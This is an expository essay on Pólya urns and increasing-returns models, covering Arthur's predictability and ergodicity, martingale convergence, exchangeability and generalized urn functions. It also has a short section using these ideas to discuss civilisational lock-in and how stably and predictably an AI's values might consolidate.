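# Pólya urns and increasing returns as models of lock-in that is certain to happen but hard to predict

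## Settling down and settling predictably are different claims

A Pólya urn is a container of coloured balls. Each step consists of drawing a ball at random, putting it back, and adding another of the same colour. According to Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007), the mathematician George Pólya introduced the urn to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. Probability theorists have since built a large family of models on it. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur found similar behaviour in markets with increasing returns, where each adoption of a technology makes it more attractive to later adopters.

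Both models show that a process can be certain to settle even though nobody can say beforehand where. For a Pólya urn that starts with one red and one black ball, a theorem shows that the proportion of red balls is certain to settle down as the draws go on, but is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. People often confuse the claim that a process will settle with the claim that someone can predict where, but an argument for the first does not support the second.

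### The basic terms

The *share* of an option is the fraction of balls, adoptions or choices that belong to it at a given moment. In an urn with three red balls and one black, the red share is 75 percent. *Reinforcement* is a rule by which choosing an option changes its chance of being chosen again, usually by raising it. If someone draws a red ball from that urn and puts it back with another red ball, the chance of drawing red next rises from 3 in 4 to 4 in 5.

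*Almost sure convergence* means that the share approaches some limit in a set of histories that has probability one, where a history is one infinite sequence of draws. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads almost surely approaches one half. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as heads on every toss, which are possible but together have probability zero.

When a process has a *random limit*, every history settles on a final value (again with exceptions of probability zero), but that value differs from one history to another. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) gives the example of a Pólya urn that could end with 80 percent of its balls in one colour, or just as well with 63 percent. The share within any one urn moves less and less over time, but the value it settles on varies randomly from urn to urn. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need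 a long explanation of random limits. The word "random" probably causes the difficulty, because it suggests a share that keeps jumping about.

### Arthur's observer

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island on which cars arrive more or less all at once. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no prior preference, but each side becomes more attractive as more drivers use it. The proportions wander at first, until one side happens to get far enough ahead that all the other drivers adopt it. Nobody could have deduced which side from the drivers' preferences, because a dog running into the road or the timing of some traffic lights might have decided it.

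Arthur calls such things *small events*, which he defines as events or conditions outside an observer's knowledge, too fine-grained for the observer's model to capture. In his formal model of adoption, for instance, the observer knows exactly what each type of adopter gains from each technology and is missing only the times at which individual adopters choose.

By this definition, randomness is relative to an observer. In a footnote, Arthur agrees with Laplace that complete knowledge of the world would make even dice determinate. Someone who knew every driver's reflexes and where every dog was could presumably have worked out the winning side. So "unpredictable" always means "unpredictable to someone who knows this much and no more", and anyone who argues that an outcome is unpredictable should specify which observer they mean. Arthur compares this to weather forecasting, where instruments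 spaced too far apart to detect the smallest eddies miss disturbances that later grow large.

With the observer in place, he can define two properties exactly. Let xₙ be the share of option A after n choices.

- The outcome is *predictable* if the observer can write down, in advance, a sequence of forecasts fₙ such that the error |fₙ − xₙ| goes to zero with probability one as n grows.
- The outcome is *ergodic* if different sequences of small events in all likelihood lead to the same result. Take two possible histories, with shares xₙ and x′ₙ. The process is ergodic if |xₙ − x′ₙ| goes to zero with probability one.

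To be predictable in Arthur's sense, a process must allow a forecast before the first draw. Somebody who watches the first thousand draws from a Pólya urn can forecast the rest quite well, but the urn is still unpredictable in this sense, because that person could not have made the forecast in advance. The forecast's error must also shrink to zero as the number of draws grows. For a fair coin, the forecast "one half" meets this requirement, since it is typically off by about half a percentage point after 10,000 tosses and by a twentieth of a point after a million. For an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, "one half" is about as good a guess as any, but its average error settles at 25 percentage points instead of shrinking to zero.

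In Arthur's results, the two properties both hold under constant and diminishing returns and both fail under increasing returns, because each implies the other. If one forecast tracks almost every history, then almost any two histories must track each other. Conversely, if two independent histories almost always track each other, the observer can simulate one beforehand and use it as the forecast for the real one.

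### What a forecaster may know

An observer might know three things about a process that settles: the possible outcomes, the probability of each, and which one will occur. On Arthur's island, drivers can settle on the left or the right, each with probability one half because the drivers have no bias, but the observer cannot predict which side it will be. Similarly, in his adoption model with increasing returns, the observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market and can calculate the probability that it will be A, but cannot predict whether it will be A.

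If an urn starts with one ball of each colour, its long-run share of red is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Given a thousand such urns, a forecaster can say with some confidence that about a hundred will settle at a red share between 40 and 50 percent. This knowledge is much more useful to someone with a stake in many urns than to someone who cares how a single urn turns out.

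Arthur's definition of "predictable" is a yes-or-no test that covers only the actual outcome, which makes it rather coarse. A process that ends at A with probability 99 percent and at B with probability 1 percent fails the test just as one with even odds does, though most people would happily plan on the first ending at A. We therefore learn fairly little from knowing that an outcome is unpredictable in his sense unless we also know the probabilities.

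The gap between probabilities and outcomes leads Arthur to speculate that an economic model which predicts accurately and with certainty may be impossible, even if econometricians knew of every future war, earthquake, cartel and technology. Their models would still be finite, so some events would be too small to include, and increasing returns could amplify those events into large differences. Unlike his results about the model, which are proven, this is a conjecture about real economies, and it depends on how much of an economy works by increasing returns.

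### The four combinations

Since settling and predictability are separate properties, a quantity can have both, either one, or neither.

| Quantity | Does it settle? | Is it predictable in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heads in tosses of a fair coin | Yes, at one half | Yes |
| Share of red balls in a Pólya urn | Yes, at a random limit | No |
| The party named first on a ballot, when two parties take turns | No | Yes |
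| Lead of heads over tails in tosses of a fair coin | No | No |

A quantity can be perfectly predictable without ever settling down, as in Page's example of the ballot. The party listed first changes at every election, but anyone who knows which party was first at the last election can predict which will be first at every later one.

The lead of heads over tails is a random walk that goes up or down by one with each toss. It keeps returning to zero, but it also eventually passes any fixed bound. Its typical size grows as the square root of the number of tosses, so it is around 100 after 10,000 tosses and around 1,000 after a million.

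Whether a process settles depends on which quantity is measured, which is why the coin appears in the table twice, with opposite answers. If dₙ is the lead of heads over tails after n tosses, the share of heads is 1/2 + dₙ/2n. The lead grows, but n grows much faster, so dₙ/2n shrinks to zero and the share settles even though the lead does not. The same happens in Arthur's model under constant returns, where each adopter picks a personal favourite. The gap in numbers between the two technologies drifts without limit, yet each ends up with half the market. The ballot also gets both answers, since each party's share of first places settles at one half.

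Past results can also affect later ones without making the long-run outcome unpredictable. In Page's "Balancing Process", one draws from an urn of maroon and brown balls and adds a ball of the colour opposite to the one drawn. Every draw changes the odds for later draws, yet the share of each colour always converges to one half, because whenever maroon balls are in the majority, the draws tend to add brown ones, and vice versa. Page calls the effect of past results on the next result *outcome dependence*, and their effect on the long-run distribution of results *equilibrium dependence*. He complains that scholars offer evidence of outcome dependence and then conclude that the course of the future has changed. The Pólya urn has both kinds of dependence, but equilibrium dependence needs a separate proof.

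### Lock-in

"Lock-in" has several meanings in this literature. For Page, it means that one choice has become better than all others because enough people have already made it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, uses it for an economy stuck on a path that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily change. Pemantle treats it as the economists' name for a random limit. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), applies it to a civilisation when key aspects of its future are almost impossible to change.

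*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) studies whether advanced AI could keep institutions and values stable for millions of years. Its definition of lock-in is the one that best fits the distinction between settling and predicting. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time and much less afterwards, when far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability.

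The uncertainty they mean is that of an imagined "hyper-informed observer" who has watched millions of civilisations similar to ours, but for whom things like the weather still count as random. This observer is close to Arthur's, but has much better data. Like someone who has watched a million urns, the observer would know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but would still have to wait to see how our civilisation turned out.

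Finnveden and his co-authors chose this definition over Ord's because "impossible to change" leaves open who is trying to make the change. If the people in charge could change course but have been designed not to want to, it is unclear whether change is possible. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and calls their definition the best he knows. He concedes that it is imprecise, since it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant".

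The urn illustrates this vagueness. Before the first draw, the standard deviation of the final red share is about 29 percentage points. If the first 100 draws bring up 50 red and 50 black balls, it falls to about 5 points. Most of the uncertainty has then gone, so the urn has locked in by any reasonable reading, but it would be silly to ask at which draw this happened.

A process whose end was foreseeable from the start never locks in, in this sense, however rigid it becomes, because there was no uncertainty to remove. A process with a random limit must lock in eventually, at least gradually. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. Nobody can predict where the ball will land while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in a slot. He uses the comparison against the view that history will always be in flux because it always has been. The comparison shows that flux now is compatible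 with rest later. He gives separate arguments for thinking that human or artificial values resemble a roulette ball.

### Value consolidation

For an AI, *value consolidation* would mean that conflicting preferences become one stable and consistent set. Suppose that training leaves a system with a preference for honesty and a preference for sparing people's feelings, but no rule for when the two conflict. One solution is what Richard Ngo calls *Value systematization*, in which the system learns to see its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. A commenter on Ngo's essay, under the heading *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, argues that systematization provides a right way to handle a conflict between two rules where there was none before. Tim Hua, in *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*,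 describes the related worry that an AI might reflect on its values and keep revising them until they are consistent. Hua did not think such drift was a real problem in the models of the time, but he thought researchers could begin to measure it.

If consolidation settles, a developer can test an AI's values afterwards without having to keep repeating the test as they change. Whether it settles *predictably* matters earlier, when someone must decide whether to let the process run at all. A developer might have excellent grounds for believing that a system will end with stable values, but no idea which values those will be. Two copies with the same starting preferences might even end up with very different values if the result depends on the first choices about what to change, as MacAskill suggests could happen with strong self-modification.

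Not knowing the outcome would be tolerable if every possible outcome were acceptable, but much less so if a few were disasters of unknown probability. For urns, mathematicians can often work out the possible outcomes and their probabilities from the rule for adding balls. No published work appears to have done this for an AI's values. For now, applying the urn theorems to value consolidation is an analogy, and it holds only as far as revising a value resembles adding a ball.

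## Pólya's urn: why the share settles at a random value

A Pólya urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, so *a* and *b* are the only parameters to choose. In the best-known case, the urn starts with one ball of each colour.

Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya published this urn in 1923, but Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, credits Andrei Markov with the first study of it, in 1906. According to *Re-inventing Willis*, which dates the work to 1907, Markov wanted to know what happens to the law of large numbers when each trial depends on earlier ones.

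### The first three draws

The urn starts with one red and one black ball. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blacks in a row are just as likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

The third draw brings the total to five balls. The urn then has four red balls only if it held three red and one black and the draw was red, which has probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. It can reach three red balls through a black draw from three red and one black, with probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or through a red draw from two of each, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. These add up to 1/4. By symmetry, the urn has one red ball with probability 1/4 and two with probability 1/4.

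| Draws so far | Possible numbers of red balls | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 |

After any number of draws *n*, the number of red balls is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to *n* + 1. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) calls this surprising, because one would expect the rich to get richer. The reinforcement is visible when we compare the urn with a fair coin. A hundred tosses give 40 to 60 heads about 96 percent of the time, while a hundred draws from the urn give 40 to 60 reds only about 21 percent of the time.

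A flat distribution at every step doesn't prove that any particular urn settles. If the share jumped to a new random value after each draw, a histogram of many urns would always look flat, but no urn would ever settle. Mailler therefore separates convergence "in distribution", which concerns the histogram, from almost sure convergence, which concerns the individual histories and needs a separate argument.

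### Why the share must converge

When the urn holds *N* balls, the next draw moves the red share by less than 1/(*N* + 1), so the steps shrink. Shrinking steps alone don't guarantee that the share settles, because the sum 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + … grows without bound, and steps of those sizes could move the share back and forth forever. The proof that it settles depends on the average direction of the steps.

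Suppose *r* of the *N* balls are red. With probability *r*/*N* the next share is (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1), and otherwise it is *r*/(*N* + 1). The expected next share is

(*r*/*N*) × (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1) + ((*N* − *r*)/*N*) × *r*/(*N* + 1) = *r*/*N*,

which is exactly the present share. With three red balls out of four, for example, the share rises to 4/5 with probability 3/4 and falls to 3/5 with probability 1/4, and the average is still 3/4.

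A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the usual example. The red share is a martingale that stays between 0 and 1, so it converges almost surely, as does every martingale confined to a fixed range. *Introduction to Martingales*, a set of lecture notes, proves this for the urn by counting how often the share can cross the gap between two values. The argument is easiest to follow as a story about trading.

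The share always lies between 0 and 100 percent, so it can fail to converge only by oscillating. It would then have to fall below one level and rise above a higher one, say 40 and 60 percent, infinitely often. Suppose an asset's price in dollars always equals the red share. A trader buys one unit whenever the price falls below 40 cents and sells it once the price exceeds 60 cents. Each round trip earns at least 20 cents. The trader can lose only on a unit still held when trading stops, and then at most 40 cents, because the price cannot fall below zero.

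But the price is a martingale, so no strategy of this kind makes a profit on average. The average number of round trips, times 20 cents, therefore cannot exceed 40 cents, so there are at most two round trips on average, however long the trading continues. If infinitely many crossings had positive probability, this average would be infinite. The share therefore almost surely crosses the gap only finitely often.

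The same argument works for any other pair of levels. It is enough to check pairs of fractions, and there are only countably many of those. Together, countably many exceptions of probability zero still have probability zero, so the share almost surely stops oscillating at every scale, which means it converges.

The proof does not determine where the share ends up, except that its average over many urns must equal the initial share, *a*/(*a* + *b*). For urns that start with one ball of each colour, the average is one half, and the distribution of shares stays flat as the draws go on. If every such urn settled at one half, the distribution would concentrate around that value, so the limit must differ from urn to urn.

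### The order of the draws makes no difference

We can find the distribution of the limit by considering the three orders in which two reds and a black can be drawn from an urn that starts with one ball of each color.

- Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.
- Red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.
- Black, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

The denominators are always 2, 3 and 4, because the urn gains one ball per draw. The numerators are always 1 and 2 for the reds and 1 for the black, and only their positions change. For any initial stock, a particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability

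[*a*(*a* + 1)…(*a* + *k* − 1) × *b*(*b* + 1)…(*b* + *n* − *k* − 1)] / [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)…(*a* + *b* + *n* − 1)],

in which the order of the colours does not appear. Probabilists call such a sequence *exchangeable*.

When *a* = *b* = 1, the formula reduces to *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) possible orders, and multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*, which proves the pattern in the table. The *n* + 1 equally likely shares are evenly spaced, and as *n* grows they get closer together and cover the range from 0 to 1. The chance that the share lies below any level *x* therefore approaches *x*, so the limit is uniform.

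Exchangeability also means that, if the results of all earlier draws are unknown, the thousandth draw has the same chance of being red as the first, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Pemantle regards exchangeability as a stroke of luck, since most reinforcement rules lack it. It fails, for instance, if a draw of one colour adds more balls than a draw of the other. Vélez (2021) shows in *Almost sure convergence of Polya urn schemes* that the favoured colour's share then goes to 100 percent.

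### A coin of unknown bias

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of two outcomes has the same probabilities as tosses of a coin with a randomly chosen bias. Mailler gives the procedure for the urn that starts with one ball of each colour. It first chooses a number Θ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then at every step adds a red ball with probability Θ and a black one otherwise, regardless of what is already in the urn. This procedure has no reinforcement, yet it produces every sequence of colours with the same probability as Pólya's rule.

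We can check this one step at a time. Suppose someone considers all biases of a coin equally likely, then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An urn that has yielded *k* reds in *n* draws holds *k* + 1 red balls out of *n* + 2, so its next draw is red with the same probability.

The coin also gives the distribution of the final share for other starting numbers of balls. An urn with *a* red and *b* black balls is in the same state as one that started with one of each and has since yielded *a* − 1 reds and *b* − 1 blacks. A coin with bias *x* produces those results with probability proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *x*)^(*b*−1). All biases were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the probability density of the final share is proportional to the same expression. This is the Beta distribution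 with parameters *a* and *b*, written Beta(*a*, *b*). *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) derives the same distribution from de Finetti's theorem.

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. If the urn starts with three red balls and one black, the density is 3*x*², which favours red, but one such urn in eight still ends up with a black majority. The result extends to more colours. If an urn starts with one ball of each of three colours, every division of the whole into three shares is equally likely.

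### Do the early draws cause the outcome?

*Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* proves that the urn is equivalent to a coin whose bias is set at random before the first toss. Early tosses reveal that bias but don't determine it. Yet a few pages before the proof, it concludes from simulations that the first handful of draws "basically determine" the long-run share, and compares them to the early decisions that chart the course of a life.

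Because any given sequence of colours is equally likely under the two processes, we cannot tell from a record of draws which process produced it, even if the record is very long or covers thousands of urns. This is a practical problem in economics. James Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, starts from the fact that people who have experienced an event, such as unemployment, are often more likely to experience it again. Unemployment may change a person's prospects, as a draw changes the contents of an urn, or some people may have been more prone to it all along, like coins with different biases. A short-term policy against unemployment would have lasting benefits only in the first case.

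Heckman notes that data on individual histories cannot separate the two explanations if the first follows Pólya's rule exactly and the biases in the second follow a Beta distribution. Such data can often separate them when drawing one colour adds more balls than drawing the other, provided nothing else is changing the urns. Among married women aged 45 to 59, he found that past employment affected current employment, but methods that dealt badly with pre-existing differences between the women greatly overstated the effect.

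An experiment can distinguish the urn from the coin even when records of their outcomes can't. Suppose someone skips the first draw from Pólya's urn and puts in an extra red ball instead. The next draw is then red with probability 2/3. The equivalent for the coin is to lay it on the table heads up and count that as the first toss. This doesn't change the coin's bias, so the next toss still comes up heads with probability 1/2. *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines interventions on exchangeable data the way the coin example does. Such an intervention sets one observation to a chosen value and leaves the hidden parameter unchanged, so later observations of the same variable keep their original distribution.

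In an urn with real balls, changing draw number *m* from black to red raises the expected final share of red by 1/(*m* + *a* + *b*). If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, that is 33 percentage points for the first draw and a tenth of a point for the thousandth. Early draws have far more influence than later ones, so the textbook's remark fairly describes this mechanism.

Every draw is equally good evidence of the final share, though. Someone who learns only that the thousandth draw was red should raise the expected final share of red from 1/2 to 2/3, exactly as if they had learned only that the first was red. The thousandth draw had almost no effect on the outcome, but it is a good sign of what the urn already contained. Showing that early accidents produced an outcome therefore requires knowing how the process works, or changing the early events and watching what follows. Observing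 that histories diverged early and then settled is not enough.

An observer who could measure the coin's bias would know the final share before the first toss. Pólya's urn has no such hidden number to measure at the start, so an observer would have to foresee the draws to know its final share.

### How quickly the forecast sharpens

After *n* draws with *k* reds, the urn holds *a* + *k* red balls and *b* + *n* − *k* black ones. From then on it behaves like a new urn that started with these balls, so the final share of red now has the distribution Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The best estimate of the final share is the present share *p*, and the variance around it is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of balls in the urn.

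One more draw reduces this variance, on average, to *N*/(*N* + 1) of its previous value. Over *n* draws these factors multiply to (*a* + *b*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. So *n* draws remove, on average, a fraction *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*) of the initial variance. The following figures are for an urn that starts with one ball of each colour.

| Draws seen | Variance resolved on average | Typical error of the forecast |
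|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 29 points |
| 2 | 50% | 20 points |
| 8 | 80% | 13 points |
| 18 | 90% | 9 points |
| 98 | 98% | 4 points |
| 998 | 99.8% | 1.3 points |

The forecast error falls more slowly than the variance because it is proportional to the square root of the remaining variance. After eight draws, 80 percent of the variance is gone, but a forecaster is still typically off by 13 percentage points. With a larger initial stock, each draw removes a smaller fraction of the variance.

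These figures are averages over histories, and individual histories can differ widely. Eight reds in a row resolve 90 percent of the variance, while four reds and four blacks resolve only 73 percent. A surprising draw can even make the forecast less accurate. If a black ball follows eight reds, the typical error rises from 9 percentage points to 11.

### Neither colour dies out

In Pólya's urn the rich get richer, but almost surely neither colour takes over. The final share has a continuous distribution, so the probability that it is exactly 0 or 100 percent is zero. Both colours keep gaining balls forever, although one may go a long time without gaining any. After a thousand draws, about one urn in a thousand still has only one red ball, the one it started with.

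The leading colour's margin in balls tends to grow, but its share has no tendency to rise or fall, because each colour's expected gain is proportional to its present size. A colour with twice as many balls as the other gains, on average, twice as many new ones, which leaves the ratio unchanged. An early lead can also be lost, since the colour that is not drawn first still has a one in four chance of ending up in the majority.

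Half of all urns that start with one ball of each colour settle with each colour holding at least a quarter of the balls. A fifth settle with one colour above 90 percent, and only one in fifty with one colour above 99 percent. The proportions lock in, but neither colour takes over completely. That would require a rule that favours one colour from the start or gives a larger share a more than proportional advantage.

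## How the reinforcement rule determines the possible outcomes

In Pólya's urn, the chance of adding a red ball always equals the red share. Under other rules, newcomers might favour the majority more strongly, or avoid an option once it becomes too common. *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* (Hill, Lane and Sudderth, 1980) covered all such rules by making the next ball red with probability *f*(*x*) and black otherwise, where *x* is the current red share and *f* can be any function. W. Brian Arthur, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski studied the same kind of urn in 1983 and applied it to competing technologies.

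The function *f* is called the *urn function*. It is *f*(*x*) = *x* for Pólya's urn, always 1/2 for a fair coin, and 1 − *x* for Page's Balancing Process, where each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour.

A plot of *f*(*x*) against *x*, with the diagonal *f*(*x*) = *x* added, shows most of what matters about a rule. If the urn holds *N* balls, the expected change in the share *x* at the next step is (*f*(*x*) − *x*)/(*N* + 1). The share therefore tends to rise where the curve lies above the diagonal and to fall where it lies below. Where the curve meets the diagonal, the expected change is zero, and that share is called a *fixed point*.

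### Why the share ends at a fixed point

Hill and colleagues proved that, for any continuous *f*, the share converges almost surely to a fixed point. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, present results of this kind as an extension of the law of large numbers. The curve for a fair coin is flat and meets the diagonal only at one half, so the share of heads must converge to one half. Pólya's curve is the diagonal itself, so every share is a fixed point and the theorem doesn't narrow down the outcome.

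The proof splits each step into its expected change, or drift, and a chance deviation from it. Both shrink in proportion to 1/*N*. The deviations go in both directions and largely cancel, so once an urn holds 10,000 balls, all its future deviations together typically move the share by half a percentage point at most. Drift in a constant direction keeps accumulating. If the curve stays one percentage point above the diagonal, the share rises by about a point each time the urn grows by a factor of 2.7, and the urn can grow by that factor any number of times.

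The share therefore cannot stay in a region where the curve stays away from the diagonal. Drift carries it out, and once the urn is large enough, chance cannot carry it back across. Pemantle sketches this argument, and Renlund's *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010) gives the details. Renlund also treats curves that run along the diagonal for a stretch. The share has no drift there, but it still settles because the chance deviations die away, as they do in Pólya's urn.

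### Stable and unstable fixed points

A fixed point is *stable* if the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below as the share increases, because the share then drifts towards that point from both sides. If the curve crosses from below to above, the share drifts away from the point, which is then *unstable*.

How the red share moves near a crossing depends on whether the curve is steeper there than the diagonal, which has slope 1. Suppose the curve crosses at 50 percent and the red share is now 51 percent. With a slope of 0.6, the next newcomer chooses red with probability 50.6 percent. This is less than the current red share, so newcomers pull the share back toward 50 percent. With a slope of 1.2, the probability is 51.2 percent, and newcomers push the share further from 50 percent.

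Hill and colleagues showed that if *f* is always strictly between 0 and 1, the share has a positive probability of ending at any fixed point where the slope of *f* is below 1, and zero probability of ending at one where the slope is above 1.

A share can never settle at an unstable point, even though the expected change there is zero, because random draws keep disturbing it. Pemantle proved that the draws can move the share some distance from the point, that the drift can then keep it away for good, and that the probability of each stays above a fixed positive number however many balls the urn holds. If the share were converging to the point, its probability of leaving for good would have to shrink toward zero, which these fixed minimums rule out.

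Near a stable point, the drift moves the share towards that point while the random deviations shrink. Renlund considers a share inside the region where the drift points inwards, and less than half as far from the stable point as the region's nearest edge. If the urn is large enough when the share is this close, the share has at least a two-in-three chance of never leaving the region.

When *f* lies strictly between 0 and 1, the process can reach every stable point from any starting share. Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1994), in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, describe a market where this condition fails. Each of two firms cuts its price until it reaches a certain market share, then raises the price. If the price difference is large, every buyer takes the cheaper product, so *f* is exactly 0 or 1 over some ranges. A firm's share has two stable values. The firm is certain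 to end at the lower value if its starting share is small enough, and at the higher value if its starting share is large enough. It can end at either value only if it starts in a middle range.

The outcome is therefore predictable in Arthur's sense if the share can reach only one limit, which then serves as the forecast. If the share can reach two limits, each with positive probability, no forecast made in advance can be sure to be right. The curve alone does not show how likely each limit is, because that also depends on the initial stock and on what happens while the urn is still small.

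### When the curve only touches the diagonal

A curve can also touch the diagonal at some share *p* without crossing it. If the curve lies above the diagonal on both sides of *p*, the share drifts up towards *p* from below but drifts away once it is above *p*. Hill and colleagues asked whether the share could ever settle at such a *touchpoint*. Pemantle (1991), in *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, found that the answer depends on how strong the drift is just below *p*.

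Suppose the height of the curve above the diagonal is about *c* times the remaining distance to *p*. The share can settle at *p* if *c* is less than 1/2, but not if *c* is greater. Drift alone would make the distance to *p* shrink in proportion to 1/*N*^*c*, while the chance movement still to come shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. If *c* is above 1/2, the distance shrinks faster than the chance movement, so chance eventually pushes the share past *p*, and drift then moves it farther away. If *c* is below 1/2, the distance shrinks more slowly, so the chance movement may die out before it pushes the share past *p*.

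A smooth curve that touches the diagonal without crossing it runs parallel to it at that point, which makes *c* zero, so the share can always settle there. But if a slight change in the rule lifts the curve off the diagonal, the touchpoint disappears. The share then moves past that point, but so slowly that an observer might well conclude it had settled.

### Following the majority

Suppose each newcomer asks three earlier adopters, picked at random, which of two technologies they use. The newcomer follows the majority of the three with probability *p* and the minority otherwise. If the share of technology A is *x*, the chance that at least two of the three use A is

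*g*(*x*) = *x*³ + 3*x*²(1 − *x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

The newcomer chooses A either by following an A majority or by going against a B majority, so

*f*(*x*) = *p* × *g*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *g*(*x*)).

By symmetry, an even split is always a fixed point. Near it, asking three people magnifies a small lead by a factor of 3/2: a share of 51 percent gives A a majority in 51.5 percent of samples. Newcomers who go against the majority dilute this by a factor of 2*p* − 1. The slope of *f* at one half is therefore 3(2*p* − 1)/2, which exceeds 1 when *p* is greater than 5/6. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, gives the two stable shares above that threshold as

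(1 ± √((6*p* − 5)/(2*p* − 1)))/2.

| Chance of following the majority | Slope at an even split | Possible long-run shares of A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 50% |
| 85% | 1.05 | 31% or 69% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 15% or 85% |
| 95% | 1.35 | 6% or 94% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0% or 100% |

At 80 percent, newcomers usually follow the crowd, but an observer who knows the rule can still predict an even split. At 90 percent, the observer can predict that one technology will end up with about 85 percent of the market, but if the two start level, either is equally likely to lead. This leaves less to chance than Pólya's urn, where the size of the majority is also random.

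The prediction at 80 percent is of limited use because the market approaches the predicted outcome so slowly. Near a fixed point with slope *s*, drift shrinks the distance to it in proportion to 1/*N*^(1 − *s*), which here is 1/*N*^0.1. Halving a small lead therefore takes about a thousand times as many adopters as the market already has. Over any realistic period, a market just below the threshold can look much like one just above it.

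Dosi and colleagues analyse the same rule for samples of any odd size. With five people, the threshold falls to about 77 percent, because a small lead shows up more reliably in a larger sample. They add that neither technology takes the whole market if some newcomers go against the majority. Pemantle shows that if all newcomers follow the majority, each technology's share goes to 0 or 100 percent almost surely.

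*Non-Linear Urn Processes* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) gives a chemical version of that last case. A molecule becomes type R or type B, whichever it meets twice first, which is equivalent to following the majority in three meetings. The mixture eventually becomes all R or all B. If a single meeting converts the molecule, the process is a Pólya urn and can end at any concentration.

### Friedman's urn

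If newcomers ask only one earlier adopter and always copy that person, they also reproduce Pólya's urn. But if they choose the opposite even occasionally, the curve's slope falls slightly below 1 and the curve meets the diagonal only at one half. Of the limits possible in Pólya's urn, only one half remains.

The same thing happens in an urn that Bernard Friedman introduced in 1949, where each draw adds balls of both colours. David Freedman proved in 1965 that each colour's share converges almost surely to one half, even when each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only 1 of the other.

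If the urn is 60 percent red, the next draw adds on average 600.4 red balls and 400.6 black ones. That batch is 59.98 percent red, slightly less than the urn, so the red share tends to fall. Any other majority, red or black, also tends to shrink.

The pull towards one half is too weak for anyone ever to notice. Halving a lead takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ (a 151-digit number) times as many balls as the urn already holds. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first colour drawn immediately makes up 99.8 percent of the balls, and after a billion draws it still makes up about 98 percent on average. The outcome is predictable in Arthur's sense, but over any period of practical interest, a forecast based on the first draw would be far more accurate than a forecast of one half.

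The early draws also permanently affect the difference between the numbers of balls of each colour. According to Pemantle, if a draw adds more than three times as many balls of its own colour as of the other, this difference grows like a random constant times a fixed power of the number of draws. One colour therefore eventually takes a permanent lead, even though its share of the urn shrinks towards one half.

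Arthur and colleagues describe a similar result with many options. In their model, new firms split off from existing ones, and a region's share is its fraction of all firms. If each new firm stays in its parent's region, the shares follow Pólya's rule. If instead a firm in any region has some chance of placing its offshoot in any other, the industry converges to a single geographical pattern that an observer could calculate beforehand from those chances.

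### Increasing returns and path dependence

These examples bear on a dispute in political science about what makes history matter. Page defines increasing returns in an urn as a rule under which drawing any colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw. He argues that such a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium dependence, in which past results affect the long-run distribution. Many scholars would call any process with equilibrium dependence path dependent, but Page reserves that term for processes in which the order of events can also matter.

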